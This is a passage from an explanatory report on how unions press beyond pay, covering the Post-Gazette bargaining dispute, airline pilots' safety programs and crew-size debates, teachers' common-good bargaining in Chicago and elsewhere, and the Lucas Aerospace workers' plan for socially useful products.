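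Most US journalists have no union contract protecting their editorial independence. Only about one in six belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited by the Columbia Journalism Review.

### The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette

The dispute at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette was mainly about pay, health insurance and who could do union members' work. It matters for ethics clauses because an employer that refuses to bargain properly over health insurance can do the same over those clauses.

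The Guild's last contract expired in March 2017, when its members had gone about 11 years without a raise. The paper, which was losing print revenue, wanted to use more freelancers, let managers do reporters' work and move staff to a health plan that it could change or end at will. The Guild's demands included a limit on the number of managers. Administrative law judge Carter (2023) wrote in *PG Publishing Co., Inc.* that the company considered this a permissive subject and refused, and that in July 2019 the Guild said it would not hold out for it.

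In December 2019 an arbitrator ordered the company to pay whatever it cost to maintain the old health benefits until the two sides agreed on a new contract (Nadelbach 2019, *Full Award and Opinion in Newspaper Guild's health care arbitration*). On 27 July 2020 the company declared an impasse and imposed its own terms, including a new health plan. The Guild had offered a week earlier to meet again, and the company had not replied.

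Carter ruled in January 2023 that the company had bargained in bad faith and that there was no genuine impasse. The NLRB agreed in September 2024. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the board's order in *PG Publishing Co., Inc. v. NLRB* (2025), observing that the journalists would have had more rights with no contract than under the company's proposals. Guild members, who had been on strike for three years, returned to work the month of the court's ruling.

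On 7 January 2026 the Supreme Court refused to put the ruling on hold. The owner, Block Communications, announced the same day that it would close the paper in May. It cited losses of more than $350 million over 20 years and "outdated and inflexible" practices under the old contract, according to WPSU's *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette announces it is shutting down in May* (2026). The Guild accused the company of punishing journalists and the city when it could have followed the law. The Guild's lawyer said the company had denied in the talks that it was unable to pay, and that claiming it was unable would have obliged it to open its books to the union.

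Less than three weeks before the planned closure, Block agreed to sell the paper to the Venetoulis Institute, the nonprofit publisher of the Baltimore Banner (Reilly, 2026, *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette rescued from shutdown by last-minute sale*). On 5 October the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal. The decision left in place the order to compensate staff for pay cuts and higher health costs, according to a union statement in Editor & Publisher's *Post-Gazette union-busters hit dead end at Supreme Court*. The union says the company owes several million dollars.

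The Post-Gazette was still publishing in November 2026, when *Welcome to the new Post-Gazette website experience* (Cooper and DeAngelo, 2026) introduced its redesigned site. In July, union journalists and local residents had launched a competitor, the Pittsburgh Progress, a cooperative whose readers can become co-owners (Mellon, 2026, *This new media cooperative invites the community to join us*).

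## How airline pilots' unions built their own safety expertise

Airlines need government approval for how they train and crew their flights, so pilots' unions can press their demands with regulators as well as in contract talks. Newsroom guilds depend on what they can win in their contracts, because no US regulator decides how a newspaper should report. The largest pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), bargains over pay under the Railway Labor Act. It also investigates crashes and helps write safety rules.

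### From working hours to crash investigations

Twenty-four pilots founded ALPA in 1931, according to Perkinson's *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (2026), published by the union. The Reuther Library's *Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA)* says they had first organised in secret because airlines were cutting pay and adding flying hours. Many also objected to "pilot pushing", in which managers pressed pilots to fly when the pilots thought it unsafe. Long hours were an ordinary labor grievance, but they also endangered everyone on board by tiring the pilot. In 1934, after the union's first big lobbying campaign, the National Labor Board limited pilots to 85 flying hours a month, according to Wikipedia's *Air Line Pilots Association, International*.

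Pilots have a more direct stake in safety than nurses or journalists do, because a crash that kills the passengers usually kills the crew too. David Behncke, the first president of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), survived a crash in 1934. According to *Accident Investigation* (Freeze, 2021), the investigation convinced him that the country needed an independent safety board. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967.

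The NTSB lets organisations with relevant technical knowledge join its fact-finding as "parties". After a crash, ALPA can send pilots who know the aircraft to work alongside specialists from the airline and the manufacturer. All of them have an interest in the outcome, since the union doesn't want its members blamed, and the manufacturer doesn't want the aircraft blamed. The parties can propose findings, but only the NTSB decides the probable cause.

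Working pilots who volunteer for ALPA's safety committees do much of its technical work, with help from paid staff. A small union would struggle to maintain such a group. The roughly 500 pilots at Colgan Air, a regional airline, joined ALPA on 17 December 2008. Eight weeks later, a Colgan flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, and killed 50 people. ALPA already had a team of investigators to send to the NTSB's hearing, as its *Colgan Air Flight 3407* (2019) describes.

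The union also had influence in Washington. Its president testified at a House hearing after the crash, as did airline representatives and a victim's father. Randy Babbitt, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also testified, and he was a former president of ALPA.

### How a voluntary safety report works

Safety specialists try to prevent crashes by learning from mistakes that ended harmlessly, as well as from past crashes. Pilots have good reason to hide harmless mistakes, because the FAA can suspend their licences and the airline can fire them. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) offers them protection in return for reporting. According to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, the agency issued its first guidance on the program in January 1997, and in 2000 the program was still a trial for pilots at one airline. By 2009 there were 172 ASAP agreements,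 covering mechanics, dispatchers and flight attendants as well as pilots.

Each program rests on a written agreement between the company, the FAA and, if the employees have one, their union. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out the procedure. If a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet too high, it works like this:

1. The pilot sends a report to the program's manager, who is usually a company employee. The manager logs it and passes it to a review committee.
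2. The committee has one member each from management, the union and the FAA. They decide whether the report qualifies, and they can investigate and interview the pilot.
3. All three have to agree on the outcome, though it needn't be anyone's first choice. If they can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report.
4. The committee may require training or counselling, which should stay out of the pilot's personnel file. A pilot who doesn't complete it loses the program's protection.
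5. If the cause is wider, such as a confusing checklist, the committee recommends a change to the company. The company can refuse, but the program's records must include its reason.

The FAA takes no action against an employee over an accepted report. With a few exceptions, neither the FAA nor the company may use the text of a report to punish its author, even if the committee rejects the report. The company can still discipline a pilot on evidence it obtained independently.

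The main exceptions are reports that appear to involve crime, alcohol, controlled substances, substance abuse or deliberate falsification. The FAA and the company can use these reports as evidence. The committee also excludes reckless acts, most intentional violations and anything the employee did off duty, and it may exclude a repeat of an earlier mistake. In these other cases, the FAA may open its own investigation using basic facts from the report, such as the flight number and the apparent violation, but not the rest of it.

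The union's seat on the committee probably makes pilots more willing to report, because somebody they chose helps decide what happens to them. But the union can't use ASAP to make the airline fix anything, and any party can leave the program at any time. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, because it rises when employees trust the program more.

### The attempt to bring ASAP to Boeing's engineers

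In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. On 31 January the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA), which represents about 17,000 engineers and technicians at Boeing, proposed an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) that the union, Boeing and the FAA would run together. It would let employees report production or design errors, including their own, without fear of retaliation, according to *SPEEA Welcomes FAA Report on Boeing Safety Culture; Calls for Change* (2024), published by SPEEA's parent union, IFPTE.

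An FAA-commissioned expert panel that included a SPEEA official reported the next month that Boeing workers were reluctant to speak up for fear of retaliation. Some also doubted that the company would act on complaints to its internal channel, Speak Up. Boeing pointed to a rise in submissions to that channel, which its *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) put at more than 500% in the first two months of 2024 compared with the same months of 2023.

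Boeing responded to the union's proposal with its own, which SPEEA (2024) complained in April would "severely restrict" the program. The distrust between the two sides continued, whatever they later agreed on reporting. SPEEA's members rejected a contract in August 2026, and the union cited their "deep mistrust of Boeing leaders". They approved a better offer that autumn, with 10% raises in the first year, according to American Machinist's *Boeing Averts a Strike by Engineers, Techs*. The union said it would use joint committees to try to rebuild trust.

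ASAP is harder to run in a factory than in an airline. Pilots need a federal licence to work, so the FAA's promise not to act against them is valuable. Most Boeing engineers hold no such licence and have more to fear from their managers, so they depend mainly on the company's promise not to punish them. Radar and flight recorders also let an airline, a union and the FAA check a pilot's account within days, whereas a design error may not show up for years. Engineers don't normally fly on every aircraft they design, so their own survival depends less on speaking up than a pilot's does.

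### The third crew member

Critics often accuse pilots' unions of using safety to protect jobs. The dispute over crew size is a good test of that accusation, because larger cockpit crews mean more jobs.

From 1948 US rules required a flight engineer on any new airliner weighing more than 80,000 pounds at takeoff. The FAA replaced this rule in 1965 with an assessment of each aircraft's workload, and two years later it approved the Boeing 737 for two pilots. ALPA bargained for a third. In 1970 a federal arbitration panel gave United Airlines' pilots a three-member crew on the 737 for the length of one contract, and several other airlines followed. Frontier's pilots accepted two-member crews in 1976, and pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, did so in 1979 after striking over the issue in 1977. By then, whether a 737 had two or three people in the cockpit depended largely on the airline's contract,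 which made the third pilot look more like a bargaining gain than a safety requirement.

In 1980 the FAA approved another two-pilot jet, the DC-9-80, and ALPA objected. An agreement that averted a pilots' walkout the following March led to a presidential task force, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. President Reagan appointed a former FAA head, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general. They held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits and published their findings in July in the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981).

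ALPA argued that two pilots could become overloaded when equipment failed or the weather changed, and that a third pair of eyes helped avoid collisions in crowded skies. It didn't generally claim that two-pilot jets were unsafe, and it conceded that better equipment and air traffic control might one day make the third person unnecessary. Airlines and manufacturers replied that automation had already done so, and that a third person with little to do could become bored and distract the others.

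The task force examined 230 accidents involving US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. It classed 74 of them as crew-related.

| Accident rate | Two-member crews | Three-member crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

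Most of the large apparent advantage for two-member crews in the first row came from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s, which had three-member crews. None of the other differences was statistically significant. The rates per departure are more informative than the last row, which favors three-member crews, because those crews flew longer routes and most accidents happen near airports.

Voluntary reports gave ALPA somewhat more support. Two-member crews reported straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-member crews did. In 37% of the reported near-collisions where a three-member crew saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third member saw it first. But nobody had verified these reports, and the task force often had to infer the crew's size from the pilot's description.

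McLucas and colleagues concluded that two- and three-member crews had "statistically indistinguishable" safety records and that safety did not justify a third member. They also rejected the charge that ALPA cared only about jobs, reasoning that needless costs could bankrupt the airlines that employed its members. But a union can gain jobs for years before an employer fails, which weakens that argument. Still, pilots on both sides seemed sincere. The task force noticed that pilots used to three-member crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while those used to two-member crews tended not to.

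ALPA lost the dispute, and two pilots became standard on new airliners, but its expertise still had some effect. The task force took up ALPA's suggestion for introducing collision-avoidance systems and recommended stronger protection for pilots who reported errors. It also wanted every airline copilot to hold the airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade of pilot licence, which only captains then needed.

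### The 1,500-hour rule

Congress adopted that last idea in 2010, after the Colgan crash. Regional airlines had been able to hire copilots with as little as 250 hours of flying. The new law required copilots to hold the higher certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours. Former military pilots need 750, and graduates of approved aviation courses need 1,000 or 1,250. ALPA and the victims' families had lobbied for stricter standards, and ALPA co-chaired the FAA committee that advised on the details.

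The union argues that passengers shouldn't be on board while a new pilot learns the job. Perkinson counts nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents in the 20 years before the law and reports that the fatality rate then fell by 99.8% between 2010 and 2024.

This comparison can't show how much the hours requirement contributed. The FAA didn't put it into effect until 2013, and the 2010 law also improved training, limited pilots' duty hours and promoted safety management systems. The period the union used also ends just before January 2025, when a collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people.

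The Colgan crash is weak evidence for the rule. The captain had joined the airline with about 625 hours, but by the time of the crash both pilots were fairly experienced, as The Air Current pointed out, and each had well over 1,500. In 50 major accidents at US airlines between 1991 and 2010, only two of the first officers had fewer than 1,500 hours, and investigators didn't cite pilot performance as a cause in either case. These figures give little reason to expect that the hours requirement prevented many crashes, though they don't show that inexperience is harmless, because they leave out the many flights that landed safely.

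Regional airlines supported much of the rule. Their trade group, the RAA, told the Senate it favored training for high altitudes and severe weather but objected to what it called unintended consequences. The airlines had trouble hiring enough pilots, and some looked for ways around the 1,500-hour requirement. In 2022 Republic Airways asked to hire graduates of its own academy with 750 flight hours, but the FAA refused. SkyWest set up a subsidiary that flies 30-seat jets under commuter rules. Bryan Bedford, a former head of Republic who now runs the FAA, told senators in December 2025 that he supported the 1,500-hour rule together with structured training.

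The charge of self-interest is harder to dismiss here than in 1981. A smaller supply of new pilots tends to raise pay, and the people who must spend time and money building hours are mostly not yet ALPA members. The safety case is strongest for the specific training, which the airlines mostly accepted.

### Flying with one pilot

The newest dispute is over whether airliners need two pilots throughout a flight. Under "extended minimum crew operations", one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. A more ambitious proposal would have only one pilot on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied both ideas.

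Supporters of smaller crews expect automation to make them possible and to cut costs, partly because long flights would need fewer relief pilots. ALPA answers that two pilots share the workload and catch each other's errors, and one can take over if the other falls ill. It argued in a 2019 white paper that the risks outweighed the savings, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *ALPA Report Rejects Single-Pilot Crew Concept* (2019).

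EASA commissioned research from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, which led to the *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). The project could not sufficiently show that one pilot would be as safe as two in current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). Today's technology couldn't adequately reduce risks including sudden illness, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking, as AFM.aero reported in *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

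ALPA has at least as much to lose in jobs as it did in 1981, but its safety case is now stronger. When the task force compared two- and three-member crews, two-pilot jets had already made more than 19 million departures in the US. No large airliner has a comparable record with one pilot. The European findings also came from researchers who had no pilots' jobs to protect and worked for an agency that was exploring how to allow smaller crews.

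EASA wants cockpits that can monitor a pilot's health and workload, among other improvements, before it reconsiders smaller crews, and Airbus was expected to continue its research. In November, ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) warned that EASA had moved parts of its work on smaller crews to a project called "Smart Cockpits" and that pressure for smaller crews continued.

Pilots' unions now seem less willing than in 1981 to accept that technology could replace a crew member. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, says automation can't make up for a missing second pilot without reducing safety, and doubts that anyone could ever make the new risks tolerable. If EASA's next study finds that a smart cockpit makes one pilot as safe as two, the unions will have to decide whether any evidence could change their minds.

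## How teachers' and public-sector unions bargain for the common good

Some teachers' unions have looked for allies among parents, tenants and neighbourhood groups, and have asked employers for things those allies want. Organisers call this bargaining for the common good. The union and its allies draw up demands together before negotiations start, aiming to benefit people outside the bargaining unit, and the union presents them alongside its pay claim. The Kalmanovitz Initiative's *Bargaining for the Common Good* dates the movement's planning to May 2014, when 140 organisers and researchers met at Georgetown University to discuss joint campaigns on issues such as affordable housing and preschool places.

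The union's community partners have no legal right to bargain, vote on the contract or file a grievance, so their influence depends on the union. The approach suits bargaining with public employers because a city has powers over housing and taxes that a private company lacks.

### The General Motors strike of 1945–46

Unions were bargaining for the common good long before the practice had that name. Days after the Second World War ended, the United Auto Workers (UAW) asked General Motors for a 30% raise, to keep weekly pay where it had been during the war. According to Time's *Finish Fight?*, the union's main argument was that high wages and low prices would make everyone in the country better off. Walter Reuther, who led the union's GM division, insisted that the company could pay without charging more for its cars. If GM disagreed, he wanted it to open its books and prove it.

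The union at General Motors (GM) offered to let three arbitrators decide on a raise. Harvey (1945) reported in a socialist newspaper that the arbitrators would see the company's records, could award a raise only if it required no price increase, and could also recommend price cuts. GM did not accept in time, and its workers walked out on 21 November 1945.

GM refused to open its books or let a union influence its prices. A fact-finding board appointed by President Truman recommended a raise of 19.5 cents an hour, which it thought GM could afford without raising prices, but the company rejected that. After 113 days the union settled for 18.5 cents, a little over half of what it had asked for. GM made no promise on prices, and car prices rose later that year.

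EBSCO's *General Motors and the UAW Introduce the COLA Clause* describes the clause GM and the union agreed on in 1948, which raised wages with the cost of living. It protected GM's workers from inflation but did nothing for other people who bought cars. The union had kept the part of its demand that served its own members. The demand to see the books survived only in the rule that the Guild's lawyer cited at the Post-Gazette. That rule dates from a 1956 Supreme Court decision and covers only employers that say they can't afford to pay.

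### State limits on teachers' bargaining

Most state laws on teachers' bargaining separate working conditions from education policy, but many subjects involve both. A smaller class means less marking for the teacher and more attention for each pupil, and states differ on whether a school board must bargain over class size. Some states prohibit bargaining over certain subjects, and others allow it but don't require it.

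Illinois allows teachers to strike but long had special rules for Chicago. In 1995 legislators gave the mayor control of the city's schools and restricted what its teachers' union could bargain over, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Bill Restoring Bargaining Rights for Chicago Teachers* (2021). The restricted subjects included class size, staffing, schedules and the academic calendar (Capitol Fax, 2019). The union could still strike over pay.

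The Chicago Teachers Union demanded more school nurses when it went on strike in 2019. Jacobin's *How Chicago Teachers Won a Nurse in Every School* (2019), a sympathetic account, concedes that the law did not allow a strike over that demand. But pay disputes stayed unresolved until the end, which gave the union a lawful reason to strike while it pressed its other demands. In April 2021 Governor J.B. Pritzker signed a repeal of these restrictions over the objections of Chicago's mayor, Lori Lightfoot.

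### St Paul, Chicago and Los Angeles

Before its 2013 negotiations, the St Paul Federation of Teachers in Minnesota met with parents and other residents to discuss what they wanted from the schools, and turned the results into 29 proposals. One would have stopped the district from doing business with banks that foreclosed on pupils' families during the school year. The district at first refused to discuss many of the proposals because it regarded them as matters for management. The union scheduled a strike vote, and the two sides settled in February 2014, days before the vote was due. The contract dealt with needs inside the schools, providing for more nurses, counsellors, social workers and librarians, limits on class size, and more preschool places.

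The Chicago Teachers Union had already published a similar programme in 2012 and struck for seven days that September. The strike affected about 350,000 pupils, and the main issues included teacher evaluation, hiring and school closures, as Sawchuk reported in *Chicago Teachers OK Three-Year Agreement* (2012). In *Schools Chicago Students Deserve 2.0* (2022), the union takes credit for 512 additional art, music and physical education teachers. The district had agreed to most of that hiring in July, before the strike, to staff a longer school day, so the threat of a strike probably achieved more of it than the strike did. The contract didn't stop the closures, and in May 2013 the school board voted to shut about 50 schools.

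More than 30,000 Los Angeles teachers struck for six school days in January 2019. They accepted a 6% raise, about what the district had offered beforehand. They also won a commitment to a full-time nurse in every school, a librarian in every secondary school and gradually smaller classes. The district gave up a clause that had let it exceed the class-size limits. It also agreed to measures for people outside the bargaining unit, including a lawyer and a hotline for immigrant families, and to let more schools opt out of random searches of pupils.

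All this needed funding, but a few months later only 45% of voters supported a ballot measure to raise school funding, which needed two-thirds to pass. Katharine Strunk, who studies teachers' unions, told Chalkbeat (*Wins, losses, and painful compromises*, 2019) that the strikers may have been too persuasive. In her view, voters had heard that the city had enough money and was spending it on the wrong things. Reuther didn't run this risk when he argued that GM could easily afford a raise, because GM didn't need voters' approval to spend its profits.

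### Chicago's housing demand

In 2019 the Chicago Teachers Union asked the city to adopt the union's affordable housing policy in the teachers' contract. Thousands of pupils were living in shelters, in cars or doubled up with other families. The union pressed the demand at the 49th negotiating session, on 8 October, and Mayor Lightfoot rejected it. In *Statement from Mayor Lightfoot on Today's CPS/CTU Negotiating Session* (Chicago Mayor's Press Office, 2019), she argued that because housing affected residents across the city, everyone needed a voice in it and a teachers' contract was "not the appropriate place" to decide it. She invited the union to join housing providers and advocacy groups in the ordinary policy process.

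The teachers walked out on 17 October and stayed out for 11 school days. WBEZ (2019) tracked the offers from each side, and together with Chalkbeat's account they show how far the union got:

| Subject | What the union asked for | What the 2019 contract contained |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | The union's affordable housing policy | No housing policy, but staff to help homeless pupils |
| Nurses | One in every school | 250 more by July 2023 |
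| Social workers | One for every 250 pupils | 209 more by July 2023 |
| Class size | Lower, binding limits | No lower limits, but $35 million a year for a joint committee to relieve crowded classes |
| Preparation time | 30 more minutes a day in elementary schools | Almost none |
| Pay | 15% over three years | 16% over five years |

The union also failed to get a new tax on sales of expensive property or dedicated money for housing, according to Labor Notes' *Striking Teachers and Support Staff Forced Chicago's Mayor to Find Money*.

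The Chicago Teachers Union's *46-1. General Provision* sets out a formula for staff to support homeless pupils. A school with 75 to 139 homeless pupils gets one full-time representative, and a school with 140 or more gets two. At schools with fewer, existing staff who take on the work receive stipends, from one stipend at 20 pupils to three at 41. The representatives enrol children, hand out bus cards and refer families to services, including housing. The Chicago Teachers Union (2020) announced that the formula produced 18 posts at 14 schools in the first year. The provision is much narrower than a housing policy, but an arbitrator can check whether a school has the posts its number of homeless pupils requires.

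The city first said it would hire more staff but would not promise this in the contract. In September it pledged 250 nurses and 200 social workers over five years if the union dropped its staffing proposals. The final contract had almost exactly the same numbers, so the strike's main effect on nurses and social workers was to make the city's pledge enforceable by the union.

The mayor had already offered teachers 16% over five years in August, so the strike hardly changed their raise. Teachers lost six days' pay and pupils lost six days of lessons, because the two sides agreed to make up only five of the 11 strike days.

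Chicago Public Schools' *Our School Staffing Investment* reports that the district had 251 more nurses and 242 more social workers in September 2024 than in September 2019. That count is from more than a year after the contract's deadline, so the district may have missed it. Federal pandemic aid also helped schools hire during those years, so the district might have added some of these staff without the contract.

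In 2024 the union asked for housing again, this time calling on the school board and the city to create 10,000 affordable homes, with priority for pupils' families (The Nation, 2024). Conditions looked much better for the union because the state had lifted the limits on bargaining and the new mayor, Brandon Johnson, was a former union organiser whose campaign it had helped to fund. In April 2025 the two sides completed a four-year contract without a strike vote, at an expected cost of $1.4 billion, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago school board approves contract with Chicago Teachers Union* (2025).

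In a later version of the housing article, also published as the Chicago Teachers Union's *46-1. General Provision*, the board and the union agree to "advocate" for housing and rental assistance for 20,000 pupils. The board must also identify vacant land that might suit affordable housing. A joint committee can recommend uses for the land, subject to the board's approval. The contract promised no homes, and an arbitrator could order the board to hold a meeting under these terms but not to build anything. The school board, which signs the contract, doesn't run the city's housing department.

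The union did better on class size, which is closer to its members' work. The new contract requires schools to add staff when a class in fourth to eighth grade exceeds 30 pupils, as WTTW News reported in *Chicago Teachers Union Educators Vote to Approve New Contract*. It isn't clear that the district can afford this. When the board approved the deal, officials expected a deficit of about $500 million the next year.

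### Evidence from 745 teacher strikes

In *The Effects of Teacher Strikes On Compensation, Working Conditions, and Productivity*, Lyon, Kraft and Steinberg (2026) examined 745 strikes in 27 states between 2007 and 2024, most of which they found by searching about 90,000 news articles. They compared changes in districts that had strikes with changes over the same years in districts that never did. Before the strikes, teachers' pay had followed similar trends in both groups, which makes it more plausible that the strikes caused the later differences.

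Five years after a strike, teachers' pay and benefits were 6%, or $7,629 a year, higher than they would otherwise have been. Schools had about half a pupil fewer per teacher. Districts paid for this with new revenue, not by cutting other spending. On average, strikes had no sizeable effect on pupils' test scores, though the study's results don't rule out a small benefit. Maths scores fell slightly after strikes of ten days or more, in that year and the next. Fewer than one strike in ten lasted that long, but Chicago's 2019 strike did.

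These averages are a poor guide to Chicago in other ways. Pay rose only in states where teachers' strikes are illegal, perhaps because unions there strike only when their case is very strong. Illinois allows teachers to strike. Strikes also tended to raise support staff's pay without increasing their numbers, whereas the Chicago contract was mainly about adding support staff.

Lyon and colleagues found that teachers asked for better pay or benefits in 89% of strikes and made common-good demands, such as housing or help for immigrants, in 11%. The 11% overstates how often unions try this, because they counted each district separately, so one statewide strike can add dozens to the total. Of the 242 strikes confined to one district, two or three (about 1%) included such demands. Organisers also count demands for nurses and smaller classes as common-good demands, but Lyon and colleagues classed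 these as working conditions, which were an issue in 56% of strikes. They did not test whether common-good demands succeed.

### The democratic objection

Lightfoot's reason for refusing to negotiate over housing resembles an argument in *The Limits of Collective Bargaining in Public Employment* (1969), by Yale law professors Harry Wellington and Ralph Winter. If a union pushes up a private company's costs, customers can go elsewhere, which limits what the union asks for. Most parents can't easily find another school system, so they press the mayor to settle when teachers strike. Other citizens who care about the same policy can vote, lobby and testify, but they can't close the schools. Wellington and Winter feared that a strong union would crowd out these citizens. The worry is greater when demands are less related to the members' own jobs, and it applies in a different form to AI staff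 who want a say over military contracts.

Organisers reply that community partners bring more people into bargaining. ACRE, a campaign group that helps to run the Bargaining for the Common Good network, describes unions and community organisations as "equal partners". Families in shelters rarely have lobbyists, and a union can get them a hearing they would not get alone. Elected officials still have to approve and fund the contract, and can usually refuse to discuss policy outside the mandatory subjects of bargaining. Some of a strike's influence also comes from ordinary persuasion. Lyon and Kraft's *Teacher Strikes as Public Signals* found that strikes more than doubled the chance that congressional candidates would run advertisements about education.

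The partners add voices, but the union chooses them, and it is unlikely to choose landlords or taxpayers' groups. Only union members vote on the contract. In March 2024 Chicago's voters narrowly rejected a higher tax on sales of expensive property to pay for services for homeless people, which was close to what the union had sought in 2019. If Mayor Lori Lightfoot had agreed to that tax in a contract, she would have promised something most voters later voted against. The objection has much less force against the clause on nurses, since the city had already said it meant to hire them.

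## How the Lucas Aerospace workers proposed different products

The shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft equipment, wanted their company to make different products. Shop stewards are workers whom their colleagues elect to represent them at the workplace. Their proposal went further than those of the teachers' unions, which asked school districts for extra services but did not try to change the basic business of teaching. In January 1976 the stewards published what became known as the Lucas Plan, with about 150 ideas for products that could keep their members employed if military orders fell. They called this socially useful production.

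### Military orders and job losses

Lucas Aerospace was part of Lucas Industries, a Birmingham group that also made car components. About half of its output was for defence, mostly military aircraft, according to McLoughlin (2017) in *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry*. Jobs therefore depended on political decisions. The government cancelled the TSR-2, a major bomber project, in 1965, and Rolls-Royce, one of the company's main customers, went bankrupt in 1971.

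Government policy had also encouraged Lucas to cut jobs. In the 1960s a state body helped companies to merge so that they could compete abroad. Lucas took over other manufacturers' aerospace factories and then began to close or combine sites. It shed about 5,000 workers between 1970 and 1975. Smith's *Socially Useful Production* puts the workforce at 18,000, but the company's official history says layoffs had reduced it to 15,000. Accounts put the number of sites at anywhere from 13 to 17.

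Workers at these sites belonged to a dozen unions. Phil Asquith, a research engineer at Burnley in Lancashire, recalled that his factory had nine, each with its own disputes procedure. He told Thorne, in *Shaping digital futures in work and society*, that this let big companies "divide and rule" the unions. Lucas could negotiate redundancies one site at a time, and no union official spoke for the whole workforce.

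In the late 1960s, stewards from different sites and unions began to meet as a "combine committee", in which each site had one vote. It covered manual workers as well as designers and engineers, who normally bargained separately. The committee proved useful in 1972, when other sites supported the Burnley workers in a long pay dispute and the Burnley workers won more than their union officials had negotiated. It could also act quickly. Asquith described how members would each put in a pound to cover the wages of the drivers who delivered parts to London's airports, so that the drivers could stop work. Aircraft that needed a new fuel pump then stayed on the ground.

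### The meeting with Tony Benn

Labour returned to power in 1974 and promised to cut defence spending and to nationalise much of the aircraft industry. On 11 November more than 30 members of the committee met the industry secretary, Tony Benn, a supporter of workers' control, and asked whether he would nationalise Lucas Aerospace too. Benn said he did not have the power to, but suggested that they list the company's skills and machinery and work out what else it could make.

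He also offered to arrange talks between the government, the company and the unions. The committee refused because it feared it would have to accept the company's view of what was profitable. Ron Mills, a committee member, said they would go from being victims of the crisis to being part of it. The refusal left the stewards free to write their own plan, but nobody else had committed to act on it.

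The meeting annoyed union leaders as well as civil servants. Soon afterwards, the Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, the umbrella body for the industry's unions, barred shop stewards from dealing directly with ministers.

### 180 letters and a questionnaire

The committee first wrote to 180 universities, unions, experts and other organisations to ask what a workforce with these skills could make. Only three people replied with ideas. Dave Elliott of the Open University proposed renewable energy and energy-saving equipment. Meredith Thring of Queen Mary College in London suggested "telechiric" machines, which let a person do dangerous work from a distance. Richard Fletcher of North East London Polytechnic had a design for a bus that could also run on railway lines.

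The stewards then gave their own members a questionnaire about each plant's equipment and skills, what the plant could make, and how workers thought it should be run. Many answers came from problems at home. John Routley, an electrician in Birmingham, recalled that people thought of neighbours who couldn't afford to heat their houses, or of villages without a bus to work.

Smith describes the result as six volumes of about 200 pages each, with designs, market analysis and proposals for training. McLoughlin gives the length as about 200 pages in total, so he may have counted only one volume or a shorter version. The ideas covered medical equipment, energy, transport, braking systems, undersea work and remotely operated machines. MayDay Rooms, a London archive that holds many of the committee's papers, includes wind turbines and hybrid power packs in its list of the ideas. A hybrid power pack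 combines a small engine with batteries and an electric motor, as hybrid cars do now.

The stewards also wanted designers and shop-floor workers to work together in teams, and skilled machinists to program computer-controlled tools themselves rather than just watch them run. Mike Cooley, a design engineer at the Willesden factory in London and the committee's best-known member, argued that automation did not have to take away workers' skill.

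Defining "socially useful" was harder. The committee's main criteria were that products should save energy, need plenty of labour to make, and provide satisfying work. One Burnley worker said that people knew a socially useful product when they saw one. Lucas's managers replied that they could not accept that "aircraft, military or civil, do not have a social utility". The committee had no agreed test to settle the argument, and the labour criterion was awkward for a business because products that need more labour usually cost more.

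### Three of the products

A heat pump collects heat from the air or ground outside and uses a compressor to raise the temperature enough to warm a building. The Burnley design drove the compressor with a gas engine instead of electricity. A power station wastes much of its fuel's energy as heat, but an engine inside the building can add its waste heat to the radiators. If an engine turns 100 units of energy from gas into 30 units of work, and the pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of work, the pump supplies 90 units of heat. Capturing 40 units of the engine's waste heat brings the total to 130. A boiler burning the same gas would deliver fewer than 100.

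Asquith and his colleagues built a heat pump in the Burnley laboratory, which he said "worked like a dream". It would have suited blocks of flats better than single houses. Managers at first rejected it as commercially unviable, although they had seen a forecast that the European market for heat pumps would be worth nearly £1 billion by 1985. The company later matched a Department of Energy grant to test it. Thorne describes it as the only product in the plan that Lucas endorsed. Heat pumps are common today, though most run on electricity.

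Fletcher's road-rail bus ran on rubber tyres, with small guide wheels to keep it on the track, and could leave the track where the rails ended. It was lighter and cheaper than a train, so it could serve lines with few passengers. The committee thought it would suit poorer countries as well as parts of Britain that had lost their railways in the 1960s. Managers objected that the technology was cumbersome and that the bus might collide with trains on the same line. Workers began a prototype with "borrowed" company time and equipment, and Fletcher's polytechnic continued the work. The bus toured the country as an exhibition for the plan, and Thorne dates its first successful test run to 1980.

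No British manufacturer put the road-rail vehicle into production, but the idea has returned several times. Smith mentions Japanese trials in 2008, and a small railway on the island of Shikoku began carrying passengers in similar vehicles in December 2021. Thorne reports that France's state railway announced a trial of an electric version in 2022.

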